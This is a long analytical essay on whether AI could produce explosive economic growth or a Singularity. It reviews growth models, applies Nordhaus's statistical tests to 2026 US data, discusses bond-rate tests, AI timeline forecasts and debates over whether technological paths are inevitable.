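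The method also assumes that firms first automate the tasks that use the most labor. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as solving large systems of equations, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. The assumption seems fair for the twentieth century, but it is less clear whether it will hold for AI that learns many kinds of work at once.

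### Slow growth until 2075, or infinite income by 2060

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their forecasts. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the richer economy pays for more research. They call this loop a flywheel and model it at two speeds.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, so their productivity grows faster than people's by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth in income starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

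The fast scenario has since become faster. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides from May, Jones (2026) calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth reaching 13% by 2040. But the scenario already starts at about twice the long-run American growth rate, so it is better read as a thought experiment than as a description of the present.

Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last few tasks: machines eventually do everything, they never do the final 3%, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Their examples of tasks that are hard to automate include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If humans always do 3% of tasks, growth speeds up for a while and then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines do everything, growth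 explodes. In the slow scenario, growth is practically the same in these futures for the next 75 years.

In Jones's summary, growth could explode, "but slowly!" He notes that more than 20 years have passed since self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005. He still expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links do not delay the dangers. Breaking one link in a chain of essential tasks does great damage, so he thinks an AI that is superhuman at software could help someone cripple the financial system long before AI makes anyone much richer.

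Estimates for the next decade differ by just as large a factor. As Jones and Tonetti report, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points, which would be more than half the average growth rate since 1950.

### Several feedback loops at once

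In Jones and Tonetti's flywheel model, a better way to train AI and a better way to lay bricks add to the same stock of ideas, which then improves every machine in the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that such a model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas.

Davidson and colleagues model each field of research separately. In their model, automating software research plus 5% of other research leads to a singularity within six years. The model's growth becomes explosive when the feedback loops between fields, together with the loop in which higher output funds more research, outweigh diminishing returns.

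Two feedback loops that would each die out alone can accelerate when they reinforce each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further improvement of 0.8% in software and 0.3% in hardware, and that a 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.8% in hardware and 0.3% in software. On its own, software would improve by 1%, then 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on toward zero. If both improve by 1% at first and reinforce each other, each then improves by 1.1%, then 1.21%, and so on at a growing rate.

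According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion in Davidson and colleagues' model, "provided that task automation advances sufficiently fast". Their model is closer to Jones and Tonetti's than their dates suggest. In both, weak links delay an explosion, but it still happens if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Automating research may matter less for growth than automating production. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI can do essentially all work. In these models, automating production alone raises growth dramatically, because machines can then build more machines. Automating research speeds up this change but might not cause it by itself. This is good support for Erdil and Besiroglu's view that growth would come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy.

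The 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation* explains why automating ordinary work could be enough for explosive growth. Factories can produce AI workers much faster than families can raise children, so an economy could double its workforce whenever it doubled its capital, and output would at least double too. The review considers nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and judges most of them unlikely to settle the matter. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is not justified.

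### The numbers behind the disagreement

Most of this argument comes down to a few parameters. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of their flywheel in a number, Φ (phi), which is roughly

Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the rate at which people improve at their own tasks (0.5% a year), x is the automation rate, σ is the elasticity, and g is the starting growth rate of total output (3%). In the version where the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero, growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1 and levels off if Φ is below 1.

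| Automation rate | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the slow scenario is only just below the threshold, and an automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would put it above. Even below the threshold, at their exact value of 0.95, growth eventually levels off at 19% a year, though this takes a very long time. In this model, the two sides disagree more about when growth will become very fast than about whether it will.

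In the table, a higher elasticity seems to strengthen the case for explosive growth, but it is difficult to reconcile with the historical data. With an elasticity of 0.5 and ChatGPT's automation rate, everything apart from automation must have made American business at least 0.9% less productive every year since 1950, which is hard to believe. If ChatGPT's rate is too high, a lower one would remove this problem but also reduce Φ. The case for explosive growth is therefore stronger if it rests on automation speeding up.

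Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones give a talk on the model, makes that case. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes nearly all of the gap to the assumption that robots will match typical workers at general labor around 2030. Jones's slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. Past machines each did one kind of task, so automation spread slowly. AI that applies what it learns on one task to others could take over many at once, and Jones and Tonetti's industry data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely reflect this.

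The argument is plausible for office work. For physical work, it depends on METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which is based mostly on software tasks. Bayesian Investor asserts that the trend carries over to physical labor but doesn't show it. The blogger also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but expects shortages of things like energy to take their place. The elasticity would matter just as much for energy, although machines can build power stations, whereas they cannot make people improve much faster than 0.5% a year.

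Coey questions other parameters. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. They also assume that research works as it did in the past, but AI might make ideas easier to find by combining results that no single scientist has read, or help researchers choose better experiments.

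The second objection looks stronger than the first. Removing bottlenecks has always been profitable, so the historical automation rate already includes a great deal of research aimed at them. But the data since 1950 don't reflect what a capable AI could do for research, and a moderate change would be enough to push Φ above 1. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, a stock of AI labor that grows with investment. Jones and Tonetti already let machines fully replace people at a task, so this would mostly amount to a higher automation rate.

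Coey admits that extensions are much easier to propose than to build. Davidson and colleagues have built one, but their figure of six years depends on fast automation, just as Jones and Tonetti's figure of decades depends on slow automation.

### Institutions and the automation rate

A machine takes over a task only when people allow it to. In medicine, for example, a hospital has to buy the system, an insurer has to cover it, a regulator has to approve it, and staff have to change how they work. The rate of automation therefore depends on these decisions as well as on what AI can do.

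Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of economic change will depend more on people and organizations than on AI capability. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually.

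Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Many people who expect superintelligence think it will soon cure nearly all diseases. Skeptics reply that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials take years because of regulations and the risk to patients. In growth-model terms, trials are a weak link. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics, but ask whether trials have to take so long and whether, for instance, computer simulations could replace some of the testing. If such reforms work, societies partly choose the automation rate. Kapoor and colleagues also don't think every delay is wise, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

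Competition weakens the argument more in some industries than in others. A slow bank can lose customers to a faster rival, but no competitor can replace a slow drug regulator. Institutional bottlenecks should therefore last longest in medicine, law, construction permits and similar fields, where everyone must follow the same rules. Those fields make up a large part of a modern economy, and if the elasticity of substitution is low, they would hold back the rest.

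Part of Kapoor and colleagues' evidence could also be explained by limits on AI's capability, which better models might remove even if no institution changed. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

If institutions set the pace of automation, people will keep doing many jobs for years after AI can do them well and cheaply. If AI's capability sets the pace, automation should follow soon after AI becomes good enough, and it should spread to open-ended work as the models improve.

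## Do today's economic data look like the approach to a Singularity?

If AI were about to make the economy grow explosively, some official statistics should already be moving. The economist William Nordhaus devised tests based on which statistics should move and in which direction. He set the threshold for a Singularity at growth of 20% a year, and concluded from American data up to about 2015 that a Singularity was probably a century or more away. The tests are worth repeating because the United States has since begun one of the largest peacetime investment booms in its history.

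### Nordhaus's tests

The model behind the tests has two inputs. Labor grows slowly or not at all, while "information capital", such as computers and software, keeps improving. If a is capital's share of income, then

growth of output = a × (improvement of capital + growth in its quantity) + (1 − a) × growth of labor

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, firms shift toward capital as it improves. Capital's share of income rises toward 100%, so its improvements add more and more to growth. Firms also make new capital out of output, so faster growth produces more capital, which speeds up growth further. In one simulation, capital improves by 10% a year, the number of workers stays the same and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%, and it exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Workers end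 up with a tiny share of income, but their wages soar.

Nordhaus checked that elasticity first because the answer depends on it. Earlier studies put it close to 1, and the data were not enough to tell whether it was above or below 1. It seemed to be above 1 for information capital alone, although for equipment it may have fallen below 1 since 2000.

Productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and then slowed, although it should rise as improving machines do more of the work. Total factor productivity, which is output beyond what extra labor and capital explain, grew only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

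If a Singularity were approaching, capital's share of income should climb toward 100%. It had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. But nobody fully understood the rise, and some of it may have come from housing or measurement errors.

If a Singularity were approaching, capital, adjusted for quality, should grow faster and faster relative to output, but the ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960. Information capital should also make up a growing share of all capital, and it did, mainly because of software and other intellectual property. On that trend, information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

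The last test addresses the argument by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that productivity was exploding but the statistics missed it. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving more than the data showed, the industries that use them would have unexplained productivity gains. He found no broad sign of such gains.

The Singularity hypothesis therefore passed two tests weakly and failed three, and the elasticity test was unclear. A separate test of consumer spending also went against it. Growth would speed up if people spent a rising share of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest, but across 89 categories of spending since 1929 they tended to do the opposite. This slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

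### The same measures in 2026

American productivity growth looks better than it did ten years ago. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The preliminary estimate was 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Over the whole year, growth was 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has averaged 2.3%, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

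Total factor productivity, the measure Nordhaus used, looks weaker. The San Francisco Fed's version, which removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, grew just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the recent pickup at all. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist of EY-Parthenon, takes a similar view in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. But Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, wrote in March that a large upward revision to the data showed signs of gains from AI. Even if Imas is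 right, the whole improvement since the previous business cycle is less than one percentage point a year.

Capital's share of income has continued to rise. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that workers received 66.2% of business income in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026. By the third quarter, their share was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the remaining share, 47.3%, grows at the pace Nordhaus used, it will reach 80% around 2096, almost exactly when he expected. If it grew by two percentage points a year instead, it would reach 80% around 2043.

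The falling labor share is the best match between the data and the model, but wage growth does not fit. In the model, wages accelerate even as workers' share of income shrinks, whereas real hourly pay rose only 0.7% in the past year. That looks more like workers losing bargaining power, as Phillips describes it, than like machines making everyone's labor more productive.

Information capital also passes its test more clearly than before, at least judging by new investment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP. All other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Part of the shift toward information capital therefore comes from companies building fewer factories, offices and warehouses.

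Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and software have now become more expensive, enough to raise overall inflation. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year, so a given AI task can still get cheaper while chips cost more. Expensive chips suggest strong demand and too few factories, which is compatible with either a Singularity or an ordinary boom.

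Falling computing prices have been a poor guide to economic growth. The blog Conversable Economist points out that computing power has become about 100 million times cheaper since the early 1970s, but American growth has stayed at its usual 2% a year.

### How much warning would the statistics give?

These results are much stronger evidence against a Singularity that builds up over decades, as in Nordhaus's model, than against a sudden one. Robin Hanson made this point in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, where he praised the tests as a good standard for future work but noted that many other economic models of a Singularity are possible.

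The first few years of an approach to a Singularity could look much like today's data. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to economic growth this year, and its contribution doubles every year. After three years it would add 0.8 points, about as much as the recent improvement in productivity growth that economists are still debating. After eight years it would add 26 points.

An example from Nordhaus suggests the change could be even more abrupt. Cutting an airplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. If weak links hold back the economy until machines can do the last few essential tasks, years of progress on the other tasks may barely show in economic data.

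GDP may also be a poor indicator of an approaching Singularity. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell imagines an economy whose only product is horses. Measured consumption doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so it can grow forever, but no number of horses would give anyone the life of a middle-class American today. Most of that difference comes from new kinds of goods, whose value an index of total output measures poorly. AI could therefore change people's lives enormously without a comparable jump in GDP, or raise GDP enormously by making more of what people already have.

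### What the investment boom measures

Investment responds to what people expect, so it could give earlier warning than productivity. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, by the first official estimate. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, while investment in housing fell.

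The boom has added less to output than it might appear from these numbers, because the United States imports most of the equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. Furman fed the extra spending into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy and found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total since mid-2024, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) similarly finds that AI investment and AI-related imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on growth.

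The true effect could be larger. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to produce small responses, partly because economists estimated it using data from calmer times. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a much higher figure from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, but that figure is hard to reach without leaving out most of the imports.

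All these estimates measure the effect of building and equipping data centers. Spending the same money on useless construction would also raise GDP. Furman's simulation leaves out any gains from using AI, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

The spending does show that companies expect AI to earn a lot of money, but not that they expect a Singularity. Suppose they keep spending $840 billion a year, Furman's current figure, on equipment that lasts five years, and want a 10% return. AI would then have to earn about $1.1 trillion a year after running costs, a little over 3% of American GDP. That would be an enormous industry, but the economy could support it while growing at its usual pace.

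The companies may also be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecom firms laid huge amounts of fiber-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to soar. It did, but many of their investors lost their money because the firms' bills came due before the traffic arrived. AI companies have another reason to overspend, since each fears losing to rivals that build more.

### Adoption and jobs

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely with the definition and with who answers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* puts the Census figure at a quarter of businesses by December 2026. But American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports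 69%, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

The numbers are easier to reconcile if many firms use AI only a little. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". The measured productivity gains were smaller than the executives believed. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand, with less from cutting costs. The survey shows little sign of machines taking over work on a large scale.

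The job figures also show little sign of a Singularity. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had small and mixed effects on jobs, mainly for people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI may have created more construction jobs so far than companies say it has eliminated. But the layoff count leaves out companies that hire fewer people, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway.

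### The interest-rate test

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that uses bond prices. Unlike productivity data, bond prices reflect beliefs about the next 30 years. Share prices are harder to interpret because they might rise if investors expect AI to make companies rich and fall if they expect it to kill everyone, so the two beliefs could cancel out. Either belief should raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation).

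People who expect to be ten times richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save at all. If many people think this way, they save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. Miller's investors ignored the end of money when choosing between shares and bonds, because it made both equally worthless, but they could not ignore it when choosing between saving and spending.

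The standard equation for this is

r = ρ + m + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. With growth of 30% it would be 31%. With normal growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 13%.

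When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in early 2023, the real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was below 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether good or disastrous, within about 30 years. They also found that real rates tended to be higher in countries where people expected faster growth, as the theory predicts.

The test detects near-certainty well but moderate probabilities poorly. Suppose a bond makes a single payment after 30 years, and its buyers think that money will be worthless to them if a Singularity comes first. If they put the chance of that at 50%, they will pay half as much for the bond, which adds only 2.3 percentage points to its yearly interest rate.

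| Chance of a Singularity before the bond pays | Added to the rate on a 10-year bond | Added to the rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A rate below 2% therefore shows that bond buyers were far from sure of a Singularity. They could still have given it a 10% chance, because many other things move interest rates by 0.4 points.

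The AI boom itself can also raise real interest rates. Furman explains that it adds demand when the economy is already near full employment, so the Fed keeps rates higher to control inflation. A rise in real rates today could simply mean that companies are borrowing to build data centers.

Interest rates could also stay low even if people expected a Singularity. Workers who think AI will take their jobs might save more while they still earn a wage. Trammell's point about new goods also suggests that people might want to save however rich they expected to be, if future money could buy an extra century of healthy life. Nordhaus wrote that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. That is hard to reconcile with his equations, in which growth accelerates because each unit of capital produces more and more, so its return should rise.

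Finally, the market may be wrong, and it is hard to make money by correcting it. A trader who bets on higher rates profits only if other people change their minds while money still matters.

### Progress inside the labs

AI itself is advancing far faster than anything in the economic data. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

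The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had also been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, above the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend. One result above the trend is weak evidence of acceleration. The index also has no natural unit, so a straight line on it could represent steady progress or very rapid growth in what AI can do.

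Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own research. In October the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published by The News International on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

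Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to progress at the same speed. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without causing any acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, or have wanted to impress. A lab could settle the question by giving some teams AI assistance and others none, then comparing how much research they finished. The comparison would show only the current speed-up, though, and an explosion depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing.

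### Forecasts of different events

The people who follow this evidence most closely disagree by decades about timing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. It also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

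The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events.

The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. An AI could replace the best AI researchers and still be a mediocre judge or therapist, and one hard-to-automate occupation would be enough to delay the institute's milestone. The institute's panel also answered in April and May, before the latest models came out. But these differences probably do not explain a 20-year gap. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also come very close to meeting the institute's definition, and the AI Futures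 Project gives such an AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028.

Neither forecast covers when the economy will grow by 20% a year. Growth that fast could come years after either milestone, but it is hard to see how it could come before machines can do most of the work.

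## Is the path fixed, or can societies refuse it?

The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast applies unless people deliberately slow AI development. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think this exception matters little because a slowdown could postpone full automation but nobody can prevent it.

### The argument that the future is already written

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

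Inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues conclude from such cases that an invention follows quickly once its ingredients exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

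Isolated societies also develop similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

They argue that bans fail against technologies with large advantages. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread over the internet.

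The remaining premise is that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Countries that refuse to automate will therefore fall far behind.

Barnett and colleagues' conclusion is weaker than their title suggests. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and claim only that people cannot forgo it forever if it offers "quick, overwhelming" advantages. But delay can matter a great deal. In Gan's model, one rule for all the racing labs delays superhuman AI by about four years and makes catastrophe far less likely. Superhuman AI still arrives in the model with or without the rule, unless a catastrophe comes first.

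The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize and "accelerate the inevitable". Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen anyway. That is a little unfair, since a company can reasonably want something inevitable to happen sooner. But if bringing it forward by a few years is worth the effort, delaying it by a few years could be too. Both sides have a commercial interest in what they recommend, since Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to assist people.

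Barnett and colleagues also think full automation would be good, mainly because it would bring new medical cures and enormous wealth. That claim needs separate evidence. Drago points out that Barnett earlier estimated a roughly one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years. Mechanize answers that people could live on welfare, investments or charity.

### Capitalism and AI as a single process

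The British philosopher Nick Land makes a stronger claim. In a conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) argued that capitalism and artificial intelligence have the same end point, an idea he said had guided two decades of work. Markets produce order without a central planner, and so do many AI systems, in which simple parts combine into behavior that nobody designed. Land thinks capitalism is an early stage of an artificial intelligence that is using people to build itself.

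*The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* (Le, 2018) traces the idea partly to Good and Vinge. Both worried about losing control of superhuman machines, but Land welcomes human extinction in exchange for minds that could understand reality better than ours. Someone who accepts Land's prediction could still see it as a very good reason to try to prevent that outcome.

Le also presents the philosopher Ray Brassier's criticism that global capitalism, however impersonal it looks, depends on the ordinary psychology of brokers, managers, workers and shoppers. They want profits, status, comfort and security, and AI gets money when it seems likely to provide those things. This objection would lose force in an economy where machines did the buying and investing, but Land claims that capitalism has been heading for AI all along. Brassier adds that Land denies human thought can grasp reality,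 so it is hard to see how Land could know where reality is going. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, accepts that automation is a real tendency of capitalism but doubts that it leads to a fixed destination, because the climate crisis could disrupt it first.

Carissimo and Korecki (2024) make a milder argument in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*. They model capital as many units, each of which lets its owner observe and do certain things. Some of those actions create more units. The whole system can then pursue growth in ways that most of its members dislike. The paper's examples are environmental damage and the arms industry. But Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that capital also grows by restoring nature and trading in peacetime, so a drive to grow does not determine which technologies get built. The model also assumes that its agents try to accumulate capital, so it cannot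 show that they must.

Effective accelerationism, a political movement in Silicon Valley, concludes from similar ideas that AI should develop as fast as possible, guided by free markets. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes the movement's faith in markets even more than its faith in technology.

Economic selection doesn't require a shared goal like the one Land describes. Faster-growing firms gain market share whether or not the process leads to a particular end, and what they sell depends on what customers, lenders and governments reward. People have also been wrong before about where progress would lead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining in the 1900s, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

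### How often do people invent the same thing?

Examples of simultaneous invention are easy to collect. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, but says that proving inevitability would require running history again. Such examples also cannot show how common simultaneous invention is, because they leave out every idea that only one person had.

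*How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that measure how often separate people make the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project would be about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers submit almost every protein model to one database, separate teams worked on the same thing in 2.9% of cases. American patent officials had to decide who invented something first for only about 0.02% of patents.

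Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if the original inventor gave up, assuming the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays the same every year.

| Yearly chance that someone else has the idea | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

A typical idea has a less than 50% chance of occurring to anyone else within 20 years. An invention can therefore be possible for a very long time before anyone makes it. Clancy uses the 10% row to illustrate important ideas, which attract more people. In structural biology, for example, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical group. Clancy concludes that the broad outline of human knowledge is robust, but its finer details could easily have been different.

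Superhuman AI clearly belongs to the trunk. Everyone in the field can see its importance, and several labs with similar skills and equipment are trying to build it. If one closed, the others would probably make up the difference in months rather than decades. The first premise is therefore stronger for AI than the general statistics suggest.

Barnett and colleagues stress that GPT-4 came only two years after the computing power for it became available. This gap is weak evidence about timing because it may have depended on the choices of particular people. Drago notes that OpenAI started as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return, and that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable.

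Inventors must also have worked independently for simultaneous invention to show that an idea was bound to be found. When the First World War cut German and Allied scientists off from each other, the topics of their papers diverged more each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. AI companies, by contrast, read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Their systems may be similar because the companies copy one another, so we can learn little from the similarity about whether other designs would have worked.

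In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks policy can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies a great deal, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. Development can take different paths because existing technologies can be combined in a vast number of ways, people explore those combinations haphazardly, and whichever option gets an early lead tends to keep it. But the major technologies tend to appear anyway because the laws of nature are the same for everyone and people can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot.

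### What isolated societies did with the same ideas

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations made independently, but it is an awkward example. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts or wagons. The Maya built a nearly straight raised road more than 60 miles long and used no wheeled vehicles on it. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans lacked suitable animals, but people can push carts themselves, and the Incas had llamas and used them to carry goods on their backs rather than pull carts.

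Knowing about a technology did not determine how people used it. Eurasians had been driving wheeled vehicles for roughly 5,000 years when the Spanish arrived in the Americas. The wheel did eventually become universal, so in one sense it was inevitable, but that kind of inevitability doesn't help predict the next decade, or even the next thousand years.

Even the same invention can have very different effects in two societies. Chinese printers developed movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but Chinese has thousands of characters, and each needed its own piece of type. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and cheap books transformed the continent.

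The choice of societies can also bias the result. Maas warns in *No True Scotland* that if historians define civilizations as societies with cities, monuments and armies, then finding that all civilizations developed them is circular. Cahokia, a powerful society in North America, had a complex hierarchy but no writing. The surviving evidence also favors some societies. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Pakistan, but lightning burned them down, and much less remains of them than of Roman stonework.

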